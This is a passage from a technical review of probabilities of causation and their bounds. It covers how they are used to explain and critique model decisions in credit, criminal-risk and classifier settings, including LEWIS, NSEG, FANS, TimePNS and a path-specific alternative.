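| People in the study | Plug-in, no strata | New method, no strata | New method, learned strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.427 | 0.543 | 0.477 |
| 600 | 0.380 | 0.441 | 0.382 |
| 900 | 0.356 | 0.399 | 0.322 |
| 1,500 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.265 |

For a study of 300 people, the simple interval without strata is narrower, and Deja recommends reporting it. The interval with learned strata becomes narrower somewhere between 600 and 900 people, and probably at larger sample sizes in less favorable populations. This evidence all comes from simulations, and nobody has yet applied the method to a real study.

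### What the software reports

The Python library CausalML has a function that takes data from a trial and a survey and returns a lower and an upper limit for PN, PS or PNS. It does not report standard errors or confidence intervals. For the vaccine example, it would return 0.33 and 0.41 whether the studies had 1,500 people or 15 million. According to its documentation, both datasets must cover the same population or be random samples from it, but the function doesn't check whether the datasets are compatible. If the untreated arm in the lawsuit had 13.5 deaths per 1,000, the function would return a lower limit of 1.5 and an upper limit of 1 for PN, without warning.

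*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) presents CausalBoundingEngine, a Python package that offers the Tian–Pearl formulas and several other methods for bounding PNS and average effects. The thesis compares the methods by how narrow their bounds are, how often they fail and how long they take. Deja's package, ibstrata, implements the learned strata and the method that produces the wider intervals.

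## How are the bounds used to explain a model's decision about a person?

A bank that owns its credit model may not need bounds. A deterministic model always gives the same decision for the same application, so the bank can run each application twice, with an attribute set first to x and then to x', and learn both potential outcomes. A trial can't reveal both outcomes for every patient.

Suppose x means that the form lists the applicant as a homeowner, and y means that the model approves the loan. The bank runs 1,000 old applications through the model twice, once with the applicant listed as a homeowner and once without.

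| Decisions in the two runs | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved either way | 250 |
| Approved only as a homeowner | 500 |
| Approved only as a non-homeowner | 250 |
| Rejected either way | 0 |

PNS is exactly 0.5. An analyst who knew only the two approval rates, 75% and 50%, could conclude only that PNS is between 0.25 and 0.5. If the analyst also assumed monotonicity, they would get 0.25, half the true value, because monotonicity means that no application is rejected for listing a home, and the model rejects 250 applications for that reason.

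### When two runs are not possible

Outsiders often have a model's past decisions but no access to the model. For example, researchers study COMPAS, the proprietary software that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, through records of its scores. If the researchers know nothing about why defendants differ, they can only use the interval that Maringgele implements for observational data, which runs from 0 to P(x, y) + P(x', y').

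If the model uses random numbers, the bank can still count how often it approves an application with x but not without it, as long as the bank can reuse the same random numbers in both runs. Otherwise, the bank can only run each version many times and compare the approval rates. If the model approves an application 70% of the time with x and 30% of the time without it, PNS for that application is between 0.4 and 0.7.

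### Editing a form and changing a life

The bank's two runs show what would happen if the form were different. Applicants usually want to know what would happen if their circumstances were different, and changing one circumstance can change others.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example with four yes-or-no attributes, in which the model approves anyone who has at least three. A rejected applicant who has none is advised to acquire the first and the fourth. Editing only those two fields on her form gives her two attributes, so the model rejects her again. But in reality, half of the people who acquire the first attribute also acquire the third, so she has an even chance of approval if she follows the advice.

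Editing the form can also underestimate the change a person needs. In another of their examples, a bank lends only to people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If only the income on her form is changed, a raise of 0.5 appears to be enough. But if she spends half of any extra income, she needs a raise of 1, and if she spends all of it, no raise is enough.

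Both questions are legitimate. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a field should edit the field and rerun the model. Advice to an applicant has to account for what else about the applicant would change along with that field, which running the model cannot show.

Plečko and colleagues show how much uncertainty can remain even when everyone knows the decision rule. In a version of their example about a training course, a bank approves applicants who score at least 1. Chance decides who takes the course, and scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for people who haven't taken it and 1 for people who have. The course might add one point to everybody's score. Or it might first reverse everybody's position around the mean, so that someone half a point above it ends up half a point below, and then add the point. Because the curve is symmetric, no survey or trial can distinguish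 these possibilities.

In the first case, an applicant who scored 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it, so the course would certainly get her the loan. In the second case, she would still score 0.5, so the course would certainly fail to get her the loan. For rejected applicants in general, PS is about 0.41 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, which are the two ends of the Tian–Pearl interval.

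### The LEWIS scores

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, an early system that used these probabilities to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations are meant to account for how a person's attributes affect one another. LEWIS uses records of past inputs and decisions, along with a causal diagram of the attributes, so it doesn't need to run the model.

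Let o be the favorable decision and o' the unfavorable one. The context k is a group such as applicants under 25, or everybody. LEWIS computes three scores for any two values x and x' of an attribute:

NEC = P(o'_x' | x, o, k)

SUF = P(o_x | x', o', k)

NESUF = P(o_x, o'_x' | k).

LEWIS's necessity score (NEC), sufficiency score (SUF) and necessity and sufficiency score (NESUF) are PN, PS and PNS within a given context. To rank attributes by importance, LEWIS uses the pair of values that gives each attribute its highest score.

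### Bounds from a diagram and past decisions

The diagram shows which covariates to adjust for, and adjustment gives P(o_x | k) and P(o_x' | k), the approval rates if everyone in the context had x or x'. These take the place of a trial. The bounds on the first two scores are

NEC ≥ max{0, [P(o, x | k) + P(o, x' | k) − P(o_x' | k)] / P(o, x | k)}

NEC ≤ min{1, [P(o'_x' | k) − P(o', x' | k)] / P(o, x | k)}

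SUF ≥ max{0, [P(o', x | k) + P(o', x' | k) − P(o'_x | k)] / P(o', x' | k)}

SUF ≤ min{1, [P(o_x | k) − P(o, x | k)] / P(o', x' | k)}.

To see where the lower limit for NEC comes from, consider 1,000 applicants with three levels of savings.

| Savings | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 240 |
| Medium | 300 | 180 |
| Low | 400 | 120 |

Suppose that, after adjustment, 250 of the 1,000 applicants would be approved if everyone had low savings. That includes the 120 approved applicants who already have low savings, leaving 130 among the other 600. So at most 130 of the 240 approved high savers would still get their loans with low savings, and at least 110 would not. NEC for high against low savings is therefore at least 110/240, or about 0.46.

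If the attribute has only two values, P(o, x | k) + P(o, x' | k) is simply P(o | k), and the limits on NEC and SUF become the Tian–Pearl bounds on PN and PS within the context. The third pair of limits does not become the Tian–Pearl bounds on PNS:

max{0, P(o_x | k) − P(o_x' | k)} ≤ NESUF ≤ min{P(o_x | k), P(o'_x' | k)}.

This is the interval that a trial alone gives. LEWIS also has the past decisions, so it could use the other terms in the Tian–Pearl formula. Those terms made the interval much narrower in Li and Pearl's vaccine example.

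The limits on NEC and SUF also leave out some information when an attribute has more than two values. In the savings example, the formula allows all 130 remaining approvals to be high savers. But covariates that remove the confounding also show how many high savers would be approved with low savings. If 60 would be, and the other 70 approvals are people with medium savings, then at least 180 of the 240 approved high savers would have been rejected with low savings. This raises the lower limit for NEC from 0.46 to 0.75 with no new data.

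### Single scores

Under monotonicity, here the assumption that a better value of an attribute never turns an approval into a rejection, LEWIS gives a single number for each score. With c standing for a level of the covariates,

NEC = [Σ_c P(o' | c, x', k) · P(c | x, k) − P(o' | x, k)] / P(o | x, k)

SUF = [Σ_c P(o | c, x, k) · P(c | x', k) − P(o | x', k)] / P(o' | x', k)

NESUF = Σ_c [P(o | c, x, k) − P(o | c, x', k)] · P(c | k).

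The sum in the first line is the rejection rate that people with x would have had with x'. It weights the covariates by how common they are among people with x, because NEC concerns only those people. We can check the formula on the earlier headache survey, with aspirin as x and relief as o. Of the aspirin takers, 80% had severe headaches. Without aspirin, 90% of the severe headaches and 50% of the mild ones would have persisted, or 82% of headaches overall. With aspirin, 42% persisted. NEC is therefore (0.82 − 0.42)/0.58, or about 0.69, which matches the PN we found earlier under monotonicity.

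If monotonicity fails, the formulas still give valid lower bounds. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) reports such scores for AI models as lower bounds because its tests give reason to doubt monotonicity. Each formula also gives only the lower end of an interval under Watson and Beckers' stochastic monotonicity, which may suit decisions that are partly random. We cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, because the same test applies to both and they always pass or fail it together.

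### Loans, incomes and criminal records

Galhotra and colleagues tried LEWIS on three well-known real data sets, the first of which is a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants. Checking account status and credit history had sufficiency scores close to 1, so improving either would very probably turn a rejection into an approval. Necessity scores were low, so an approved applicant would seldom lose the loan if one attribute got worse, presumably because the others would still be good enough.

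The second is a set of American census records, for which the model predicts whether a person has a high income. Age scored high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Galhotra and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the figures for married people reflect household income. Young people are less likely to be married, but growing older doesn't guarantee marriage. Changing marital status also had a larger effect on older people than on younger ones.

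For COMPAS, the number of prior crimes had the highest score. Additional prior or juvenile crimes raised the risk scores of Black defendants more than those of white defendants, and having fewer crimes benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Galhotra and colleagues did not advise defendants on how to lower their scores, because nobody can change past crimes.

All these results are single scores without intervals, although some of the models, such as random forests, need not be monotone. Monotonicity is especially doubtful for age and income, since many people earn less after they retire. If monotonicity fails but the diagram is correct, the scores are still lower limits. A sufficiency score near 1 therefore remains near 1, but a low necessity score could be far too low. This makes the finding that credit history can get someone a loan safer than the finding that approved applicants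 would be unlikely to lose approval if an attribute were worse.

### Checks against known answers

Nobody knows the true scores for real applicants, so Galhotra and colleagues also simulated loan applications from equations they had written. In the simulation, age and sex affect the credit decision only through other attributes, such as savings. LEWIS's estimates were close to the true scores for all the attributes. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among a model's inputs, did not detect the influence of age and sex.

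That result reflects the difference between changing the age entered into a model and changing the person's actual age. If a model never uses age directly, editing the age field doesn't change the prediction, so a method that studies the model's inputs should give age little or no credit. LEWIS estimates what would have happened if the person had been older and had saved more as a result. On the real data, Galhotra and colleagues compare LEWIS with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, but they can judge the explanations only by how sensible they seem.

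In another simulation, Galhotra and colleagues broke monotonicity by changing the equations so that being older helped some applicants and hurt others. They measured the violation as P(o'_x | o, x'), the share of approved people with the attribute's lower value who would be rejected with the higher one. When this share was below 0.25, the scores were within 5% of their true values and the attributes kept their correct order.

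This tolerance does not carry over to other data. NESUF is too low by exactly the share of people whom the higher value would hurt. If there is no confounding, that share is the violation multiplied by the approval rate at the lower value. With a violation of 0.25, the score is 2.5 percentage points too low if the model approves 10% of people with the lower value, but 20 points too low if it approves 80% of them. In the homeowner example, the violation is 0.5 and the approval rate for non-homeowners is 50%, which accounts for the missing 25 points.

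*Decomposition of Probabilities of Causation with Two Mediators* (2025) also reports large errors in a later simulation when monotonicity failed badly. When it failed moderately, the estimate of the part of PNS that doesn't pass through either mediator was 0.048, while the true value was 0.039. The estimate stayed at 0.048 as the sample grew, but its 95% confidence interval narrowed from 0–0.188 to 0.040–0.057, which just excludes the true value.

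### Later use of LEWIS

Anadiotis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, reran the experiments and fully reproduced most of the results, with a few small numerical differences that did not affect the conclusions. This cannot test whether the causal diagrams were right, because the rerun used the same code and data.

Wang, Galhotra and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration of Generating Explanations for Black-Box Algorithms Using Lewis*, present an open-source version in which the user supplies the causal model. The method is also available in the Python package lingam, whose tutorial, *Causal Explanations with LEWIS*, shows how to use it. The package's function takes a table of data, the two values to compare and, optionally, a context and a list of covariates to adjust for. A user who leaves that list empty implicitly assumes that there is no confounding.

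*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) extends the scores to images. It computes necessity separately for increasing and decreasing an attribute, such as how old a face looks. If a generator can redraw an image with only that attribute changed, one can run the classifier on both versions and count how often its output changes, as the bank did with its forms. The scores then depend on whether the generator keeps everything else the same.

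### Credit ratings without a known diagram

Most companies don't have a causal diagram of their customers. Without one, LEWIS assumes that P(o | x) equals P(o_x), which is wrong whenever the attribute is confounded. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka, 2024) presents a way to learn the diagram from data instead, using algorithms that infer causal direction from statistical patterns.

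The first test used 5,000 simulated cases with seven attributes and known causal links, and was repeated 100 times. When the links were linear and the random influences did not follow a bell curve, as the algorithm DirectLiNGAM requires, using the learned diagram reduced the average error in NESUF from 0.171 to 0.003. The rank correlation between the estimated and true order of the attributes rose from 0.61 to 0.99.

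When the random influences did follow a bell curve, the same algorithm increased the error. Without additional knowledge about the diagram, its average error was 0.36, compared with 0.19 when no diagram was used. When the links were nonlinear, the estimated order of the attributes was less accurate with every algorithm tested. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that monotonicity may have failed in these cases.

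They then explained a random forest that predicted whether Shiga Bank, a regional bank in Japan, gave a company a high or low credit rating. The data covered 14,018 business customers, and the model used each company's industry, capital, number of employees, annual sales, and total liabilities and equity. In the learned diagram, industry affects everything else, and capital affects sales and total liabilities and equity. Industry had the highest NESUF. Capital's score was much lower when calculated without the diagram, because that calculation misses some of capital's effect through the other attributes.

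The ranking fits what bankers would expect, but there are no true scores to compare it with. Industries also have no natural order, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a "higher" industry never to hurt a company. Even if industries were ordered by their average ratings, a company might still do worse in an industry with a higher average.

Takahashi and colleagues also print a formula for the necessity score that uses P(o'_x'), the rejection rate if *everyone* had x', where the original uses that rate for only the people who have x. With confounding, the two rates can differ greatly. For the headache survey, the printed formula gives (0.70 − 0.42)/0.58, or about 0.48, but the true value is at least 0.69 according to the data. They also describe a sufficiency score of 0.8 as a chance of at most 80% that a rejected person would be approved. A correctly calculated score is the exact chance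 under monotonicity and a minimum otherwise.

### One person's complete record

LEWIS can describe an applicant in detail, but its context can include only attributes that the cause does not affect. A bank that wants to know how an applicant's job affected the decision cannot include her savings in the context if the job helped her save. This wastes information, because the bank knows her savings.

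Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, show how to use everything in the record. They assume that the hidden influences on each variable are independent of those on the others. Their simplest example can be adapted to a loan. Suppose a steady job affects approval only through savings. Of people with a steady job, 60% have large savings, compared with 30% of people without one. The bank approves 80% of people with large savings and 20% of the rest. It approves an applicant who has a steady job and large savings. Would it have approved her without the job?

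Without the job, at most 30% of people would have large savings, while 60% have them with it. So the chance that she would still have large savings is at most 0.3/0.6, or one half. If she would not, the chance that the bank would still approve her is at most 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. Her overall chance of approval without the job is therefore at most

0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.625.

PN is at least 0.375 and could be as high as 1. If we ignored her savings, the lower limit would be about 0.32.

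Access to the model would narrow this interval further. Suppose the bank lowers the savings on her form, changes nothing else and finds that the model rejects her. Then she could have been approved without the job only if she would still have had large savings. The probability of that is at most 0.5, so PN is at least 0.5. Running the model shows how it would have treated her with small savings, but the probability that she would have had small savings without the job can still only be bounded.

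For longer chains of causes, the method repeats these steps backward from the decision. Zhou and Sun prove that a single causal model can attain the limits at all the steps, so the final interval is sharp. They also show that if every variable is binary and equals 1 in the record, the answer under monotonicity is again the lowest value in the interval.

Intervals can be enough to rank causes. Zhou and Sun consider an invented industrial accident with both a cooling fault and a faulty feed mixture. They find that repairing the cooling would have prevented the severe shutdown with a probability between 0.67 and 0.97, and correcting the feed with a probability between 0.12 and 0.22. The cooling fault matters more wherever the true values lie within these intervals. LEWIS ranks attributes by single scores, and its ranking would be safe if the intervals behind the scores were as far apart as these.

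Bounds computed from real data on people may be much less informative. Zhou and Sun studied 5,530 adults in an American health survey and took the record of someone who was inactive, rated their diet as fair or poor, and had a history of heart disease and the most severe category of high blood pressure. Only 42 people had that exact record. The estimated probability that being active would have prevented the severe high blood pressure was between 0.013 and 1, and allowing for sampling error widened the range to 0–1. The best result was for removing the heart disease, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.97, which widened to 0.27 to 1 after allowing for sampling error. These figures are also valid only if the four variables share no hidden causes, which is hard to believe about diet, exercise and heart disease.

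### Advice to a rejected applicant

Recourse means changing a rejection by changing one's circumstances. LEWIS looks for the cheapest change, among the attributes a person can alter, whose sufficiency score is at least some threshold α. Let a' be the person's current values for those attributes and a the recommended ones. Among people with a' in context k, the lower limit for PS is

[P(o_a | a', k) − P(o | a', k)] / P(o' | a', k).

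LEWIS requires this to be at least α. Multiplying by P(o' | a', k), which is 1 − P(o | a', k), and rearranging gives

P(o_a | a', k) ≥ α + (1 − α) · P(o | a', k).

The constraint on recourse is therefore the lower bound on PS, rewritten. For example, if the model approves 20 and rejects 80 of 100 applicants who look the same in the context, and α is 0.9, the advice must raise the number of approvals to at least 92. At most eight people would be rejected after following it, so at least 72 of the 80 rejected applicants (90%) would be approved.

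This guarantee holds without monotonicity because it allows for the change harming some of the 20 approved applicants. Calculating P(o_a | a', k) still requires a correct diagram. In a simulation with 1,000 rejected applicants and a threshold of 0.9, LEWIS met the threshold for every applicant at the lowest possible cost.

The 90% is a proportion of similar applicants. In a deterministic model, each applicant would either certainly succeed or certainly fail, as in the training course example.

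### Applying a second time

The definition of PS also holds a person's hidden circumstances fixed, as if she could go back and apply again on the same day. In practice, applicants follow the advice and return months later, when those circumstances may have changed. Plečko and colleagues therefore argue that a counterfactual is the wrong target for recourse.

They illustrate this with an exam. A student's score is twice her ability, minus her stress, plus her sleep, plus one point if she attended office hours. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend scored 0. Had she attended, with the same ability, stress and sleep, she would have scored 1 and passed.

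If she attends now and retakes the exam in two weeks, her ability will be the same but her stress and sleep will be different. Her expected score is 1, so she has only an even chance of passing. If someone also knew that her ability was one standard deviation above average, the chance would be about 0.92. Plečko and colleagues give 0.76 for this case because they count her ability once, although their equation includes it twice.

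Predicting a second attempt from ordinary data relies on assuming that a person's permanent traits stay the same and that temporary circumstances vary as they did before. The assumption fails if people improve with practice, as they may on a standardized test. If it holds, past data show how the scores of people who attend office hours are distributed, but not how one person's second score depends on her first.

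Plečko and colleagues fill this gap with a formula called Frank's copula, which has one adjustable number, τ. If τ is 1, people keep their rank from one attempt to the next. If τ is 0, the second rank is unrelated to the first, and if τ is negative, people who did well the first time tend to do badly the second. In the training-course example, a τ of 1 corresponds to adding a point to everyone's score, and a τ of −1 to reversing everyone's position before adding the point. Choosing τ therefore means choosing a point in the Tian–Pearl interval. Ordinary data can't determine τ, so Plečko and colleagues recommend trying several values.

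The results of a person's first and second attempts can both be observed, unlike their two potential outcomes. A bank can record the same people before and after they follow its advice, then use the pairs to estimate τ and test whether the copula fits. If it doesn't fit, another method from Plečko and colleagues learns the effects of the advice from the pairs without the copula.

Such records cover only people the model rejected the first time, since nobody else has a reason to reapply. The methods also assume that whether a rejected person follows the advice depends only on recorded attributes. If unusually determined people are more likely both to follow the advice and to succeed, the bank will overestimate how well the advice would work for everyone else. Plečko and colleagues leave that case to future work.

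## Which other explanation methods use the bounds, and which compute something else?

LEWIS is one of several methods that score parts of a model's input for necessity and sufficiency. Watson and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest sets of features with guaranteed necessity or sufficiency, and Balkir and colleagues (2022) scored the individual tokens (words or word fragments) of a text. Later methods also use Pearl's terms but often change what counts as the cause, what replaces it when it is absent, or which cases the probability describes.

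### Maximizing a lower bound on PNS

A graph neural network makes predictions about graphs, such as a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents NSEG, a method that looks for the part of a graph that best explains a prediction. In the paper's illustration, a model labels a chat group "Sport Lover Group" based on its members' hobbies and social connections. A few soccer fans may be necessary for the label but not sufficient. Almost the whole group is sufficient, but it includes people who only like snacks. The best explanation consists of all the sports fans and nobody else.

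The cause x is that the network receives only the selected part of the graph. NSEG deletes the other links and sets the other members' features to zero. The cause is absent (x') when the network receives any other part instead. With y as the original label, NSEG maximizes

max{0, P(y_x) + P(y'_x') − 1}.

Since P(y'_x') = 1 − P(y_x'), this is the lower bound on PNS that a trial alone gives. The bound equals PNS under monotonicity, but Cai and colleagues do not expect monotonicity to hold throughout the search.

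The explanation with the highest lower bound on PNS may not have the highest PNS. Suppose one part of the graph gives the original label with probability 0.9, and its alternatives do so with probability 0.5. PNS is then between 0.4 and 0.5. For another part, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.35, so PNS is between 0.35 and 0.65. NSEG would choose the first part, although the second may have a much higher PNS.

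NSEG treats the network's confidence in a label as the probability of that label, which is the only reason PNS has an interval instead of an exact value. The network is deterministic, so one can compute PNS exactly by running the network on each part and checking which label it ranks highest. If it gives the original label for the selected part and a different label for 80% of the alternatives, PNS is 0.8.

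The score also depends on which alternatives one tries. Without other information, Cai and colleagues give equal weight to alternatives that differ in their links, in their members' features, or in both.

They also try maximizing PN or PS alone, and give P(y'_x') as a lower bound for PN. PN equals P(y'_x') if the outcomes under the two conditions are independent, but it can be lower, for instance under monotonicity, so P(y'_x') is not always a lower bound.

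### Disturbing the other features instead

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, FANS, that uses a different kind of cause. The cause is a disturbance that resets each chosen feature to a neutral value with probability one half, and the effect is a change in the model's output.

FANS is designed for cases where ordinary perturbation tests cannot tell features apart. Suppose a model outputs 1 if its first feature exceeds its second by more than 1, and ignores its third. For the input (1, 1, 1), resetting any of the features to zero leaves the output at 0, so an ordinary test gives the first and third features the same score. FANS also perturbs similar inputs from the data. For some of these, resetting the first feature changes the output, but resetting the third never does.

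FANS represents the absence of the cause by disturbing all the features except the chosen ones. If it left the input alone instead, PN would always be 1, because the output of an undisturbed input doesn't change. FANS takes the inputs whose output changed when the chosen features were disturbed, and defines PN as the share of them that would have kept their output if the other features had been disturbed instead. It estimates this share by drawing similar inputs from the data and rerunning the model, so it needs no bounds.

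FANS's PN can differ greatly from Pearl's, because it in effect measures whether the chosen features are the only ones that matter. Suppose a bank approves only people with both a high income and large savings. An approved applicant would have been rejected with a low income, so Pearl's PN for income is 1. But resetting her savings would also change the decision, so FANS gives income a PN of only one half, and even that is only because the random disturbance leaves her savings unchanged half the time.

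Chen and colleagues define a feature's importance as its highest probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) over all neighborhood sizes and all thresholds for what counts as a change. But their method, FANS, sets both by rules of thumb, so the score it reports may not be the highest.

FANS did well in tests that remove or keep the features it selects. On Citeseer, a network of research papers linked by citations, removing the features FANS selected changed 76% of predictions, compared with 16% for NSEG. Keeping only the selected features changed no predictions with either method. Without its necessity component, FANS still selected features that preserved predictions when kept, but removing them changed fewer predictions. These tests show that the selected features affect the model, but not that the scores are accurate probabilities of causation.

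### Comparing inputs inside and outside a region

Some explanations take the form of a rule, such as "the model approves applicants with incomes above $50,000". *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SNRE, a method that looks for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs such that the output is in B when, and only when, the input is in A. Choosing A to be every input whose output is in B would give a perfect score, but for a neural network that region is usually too irregular to describe, so SNRE searches among regions with simple shapes.

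The cause is that the input lies in A. To remove it, SNRE draws another input from the data outside A. It draws the two inputs independently, so its PNS is the product of two rates:

P(output in B | input in A) · P(output not in B | input not in A).

Watson and Beckers get the same product for a random model with no latent variables. But SNRE compares two unrelated inputs, so its score does not describe what would have happened to either input if that input had been different. A region that has nothing to do with the output can score as high as 0.25 when half of all outputs are in B.

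The score can also be high for a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a bank approves everyone with large savings and ignores income, but 90% of high earners have large savings and only 10% of low earners do. The region "high income" then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although editing the income on a form would never change a decision. Chen and colleagues treat the whole input as having no earlier causes, which justifies using conditional probabilities for the input as a whole, but not for one feature that is correlated with others.

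### Conditioning on the result of another intervention

*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, July 2026) presents TimePNS, which marks the parts of a time series that explain a classifier's output. In a heart recording, for example, two patterns may often occur together during a heart attack. Either may be enough for the model's diagnosis, even if the model relies mainly on one and removing the other doesn't change the diagnosis.

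For Ma and colleagues, the cause is keeping the marked parts and replacing the rest with noise based on the training data. The cause is absent when the marked parts are replaced and the rest is kept. They define PS as the probability that keeping the marked parts preserves the output, given that removing them changes it, and PN as the probability that removing the marked parts changes the output, given that keeping them preserves it.

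Pearl's PS conditions on what happened to a case, x' and y'. Here the condition is y'_x', the result of an intervention. The new definitions are therefore equivalent to

PS = PNS / P(y'_x') and PN = PNS / P(y_x).

Under strong exogeneity, these equal Pearl's PS and PN. With confounding they can differ, as they do in the earlier survey of 1,000 people with headaches. There we assume monotonicity, and taking aspirin represents keeping the marked parts.

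| Score | Group that the score describes | Size of group | Relief only with aspirin | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's PS | Took no aspirin and got no relief | 290 | 200 | 0.69 |
| PS in TimePNS | Would get no relief without aspirin | 700 | 400 | 0.57 |
| Pearl's PN | Took aspirin and got relief | 290 | 200 | 0.69 |
| PN in TimePNS | Would get relief with aspirin | 700 | 400 | 0.57 |

The change makes sense for a model because an experimenter can apply both interventions to every recording, and neither is what actually happened. It would be wrong for a court, which has to consider people who took the drug and had the outcome.

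For any single recording, the conditioning has no effect because TimePNS draws the noise for the marked and unmarked parts independently, which makes the results of the two interventions independent. PS is therefore how often keeping the marked parts preserves the output.

TimePNS doesn't use these probabilities in training, because Ma and colleagues think optimizing PNS directly takes too much computation. It first learns to mark the parts of a recording that preserve the model's output. It then estimates hidden factors behind the recording, changes one factor at a time, works out the effects on the others and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as 0.3 toward necessity, even though the model's decision would stay the same if there were two classes.

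The necessity step seems to help. In one recording from an epilepsy data set, removing the half of the time steps that TimePNS ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.740. The same test lowered it by 0.001 for the older method TimeX and by 0.514 for its successor, TimeX++.

### Training a model for a high PNS

The methods so far explain an existing model, but PNS can also guide how a model learns its features. Wang and Jordan proposed this in 2021 for representation learning, in which a model learns to summarize complex data with a smaller set of features. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) write in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that Wang and Jordan used probabilities of causation to define computable criteria for features that are efficient, disentangled from one another and not based on spurious correlations.

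A training objective must be computable. For features and real-world labels, a natural choice is the lower bound that NSEG also uses, P(y_x) − P(y_x'). This bound is valid without monotonicity, but anyone estimating it from observational data alone must assume they have accounted for all the confounding between the features and the label.

A method doesn't need a lower bound if the outcome is the model's own prediction. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses PNS to train image classifiers that learn new classes, such as new species of birds, in stages. To avoid forgetting old classes, these classifiers freeze their existing features and add new ones at each stage. The new features may capture only enough detail to tell the current species apart, but not enough to distinguish them from similar species at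 other stages.

The CPNS method treats the new features computed from an image as the cause, and removes them by substituting features shifted toward those of similar images from a competing class. The features are sufficient if the classifier gives the correct label with them, and necessary if it no longer does so after the substitution. Because the classifier can be run both ways, PNS can be computed directly as the share of images that meet both conditions. Training penalizes the model when it still gives the correct label after a substitution.

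PNS here depends on the substitution rule. If the substituted features were very unlike the originals, almost any feature would seem necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' causal diagram, the species determines the bird's appearance, so PNS can only describe the features' effect on the *predicted* species, not the true one. They report better accuracy on seven image data sets, which supports CPNS as a training method whether or not one accepts its causal interpretation.

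### Alice's unchecked credit

In September 2026 Urbaniak and colleagues raised the more basic objection that PN, PS and PNS ignore which causal path was active in the case at hand. They imagine an "Old Boys' Club Bank" that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Good credit would not have helped her, because the bank would not have looked at it. Being a man would not have helped either, because she would have failed the check. Her gender and her bad credit therefore each have a PN of 0, although the bank rejected her because of her gender.

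In a probabilistic version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It approves 90% of the women who pass the check and none who fail, and all of the men who pass and 5% of those who fail. Alice and Bob both have bad credit, and the bank rejects both.

With good credit, Alice would have had a 20% chance of a credit check and then a 90% chance of a loan, so her credit has a PNS of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. As a man with bad credit, she would have had a 90% chance of a check and then a 5% chance of a loan, so her gender has a PNS of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. PNS therefore ranks credit above gender, although the bank never checked her credit. Bob's scores of 0.86 for credit and 0 for gender are more sensible.

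Part of the problem is that the calculation for Alice leaves out the known fact that the bank did not check her. If we also condition on that fact, her credit has a PN of 0, because better credit would not have led to a check. Her gender now ranks first, with a PN of about 0.04, if we assume, as Urbaniak and colleagues do, that changing someone from a woman to a man would never stop the bank from checking them. Urbaniak and colleagues conclude that conditioning does not solve the problem, but they consider conditioning only on her gender or her credit.

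They also argue that credit deserves some responsibility because the bank may have checked Alice's credit. That is inconsistent with the claim that it never did. But the objection still applies if nobody knows whether the bank checked, because there is then an 80% chance that it rejected Alice without looking at her credit, yet credit has four times the PNS of gender.

A PN of 0.04 for gender also seems far too low if one wants to know why the bank rejected Alice. It is, however, the correct probability that she would have got the loan if she had been a man with the same bad credit. That probability matters for predicting the effect of a change, but assigning blame also requires knowing how the decision came about.

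Tian and Pearl note in the conclusion of their 2000 paper that PN and PS are "too crude" for processes with several stages, and that definitions of causation and explanation must include the steps between cause and effect.

### Holding part of the story fixed

Urbaniak and colleagues' remedy, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), involves changing the suspected cause while holding some other facts fixed. The idea comes from the philosophy of actual causation, which studies what caused a particular event. In the version without chance, if we make Alice a man but keep the fact that she did not fail a credit check, she gets the loan. Improving her credit while keeping that same fact still makes no difference.

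To score Alice's gender in the version with chance, PCI goes through these steps many times:

1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank would check her as a woman and as a man.
2. Choose whether to change her gender alone or her gender and credit together.
3. Choose whether to hold fixed the result "failed a check" or "did not fail a check".
4. Run the model with her actual attributes and again with the changed ones, using the same chance events.
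5. Count the draw if she is rejected in the first run and gets the loan in the second.

The scores are 0.263 for Alice's gender and 0.199 for her credit. Gender ranks first only because PCI can hold the check result fixed. If it never does, gender scores 0.210 and credit 0.240. The printed scores multiply twice by the two-thirds chance of selecting the attribute, although the definition does so only once. The correct values are about 0.39 and 0.30, which doesn't change the ranking.

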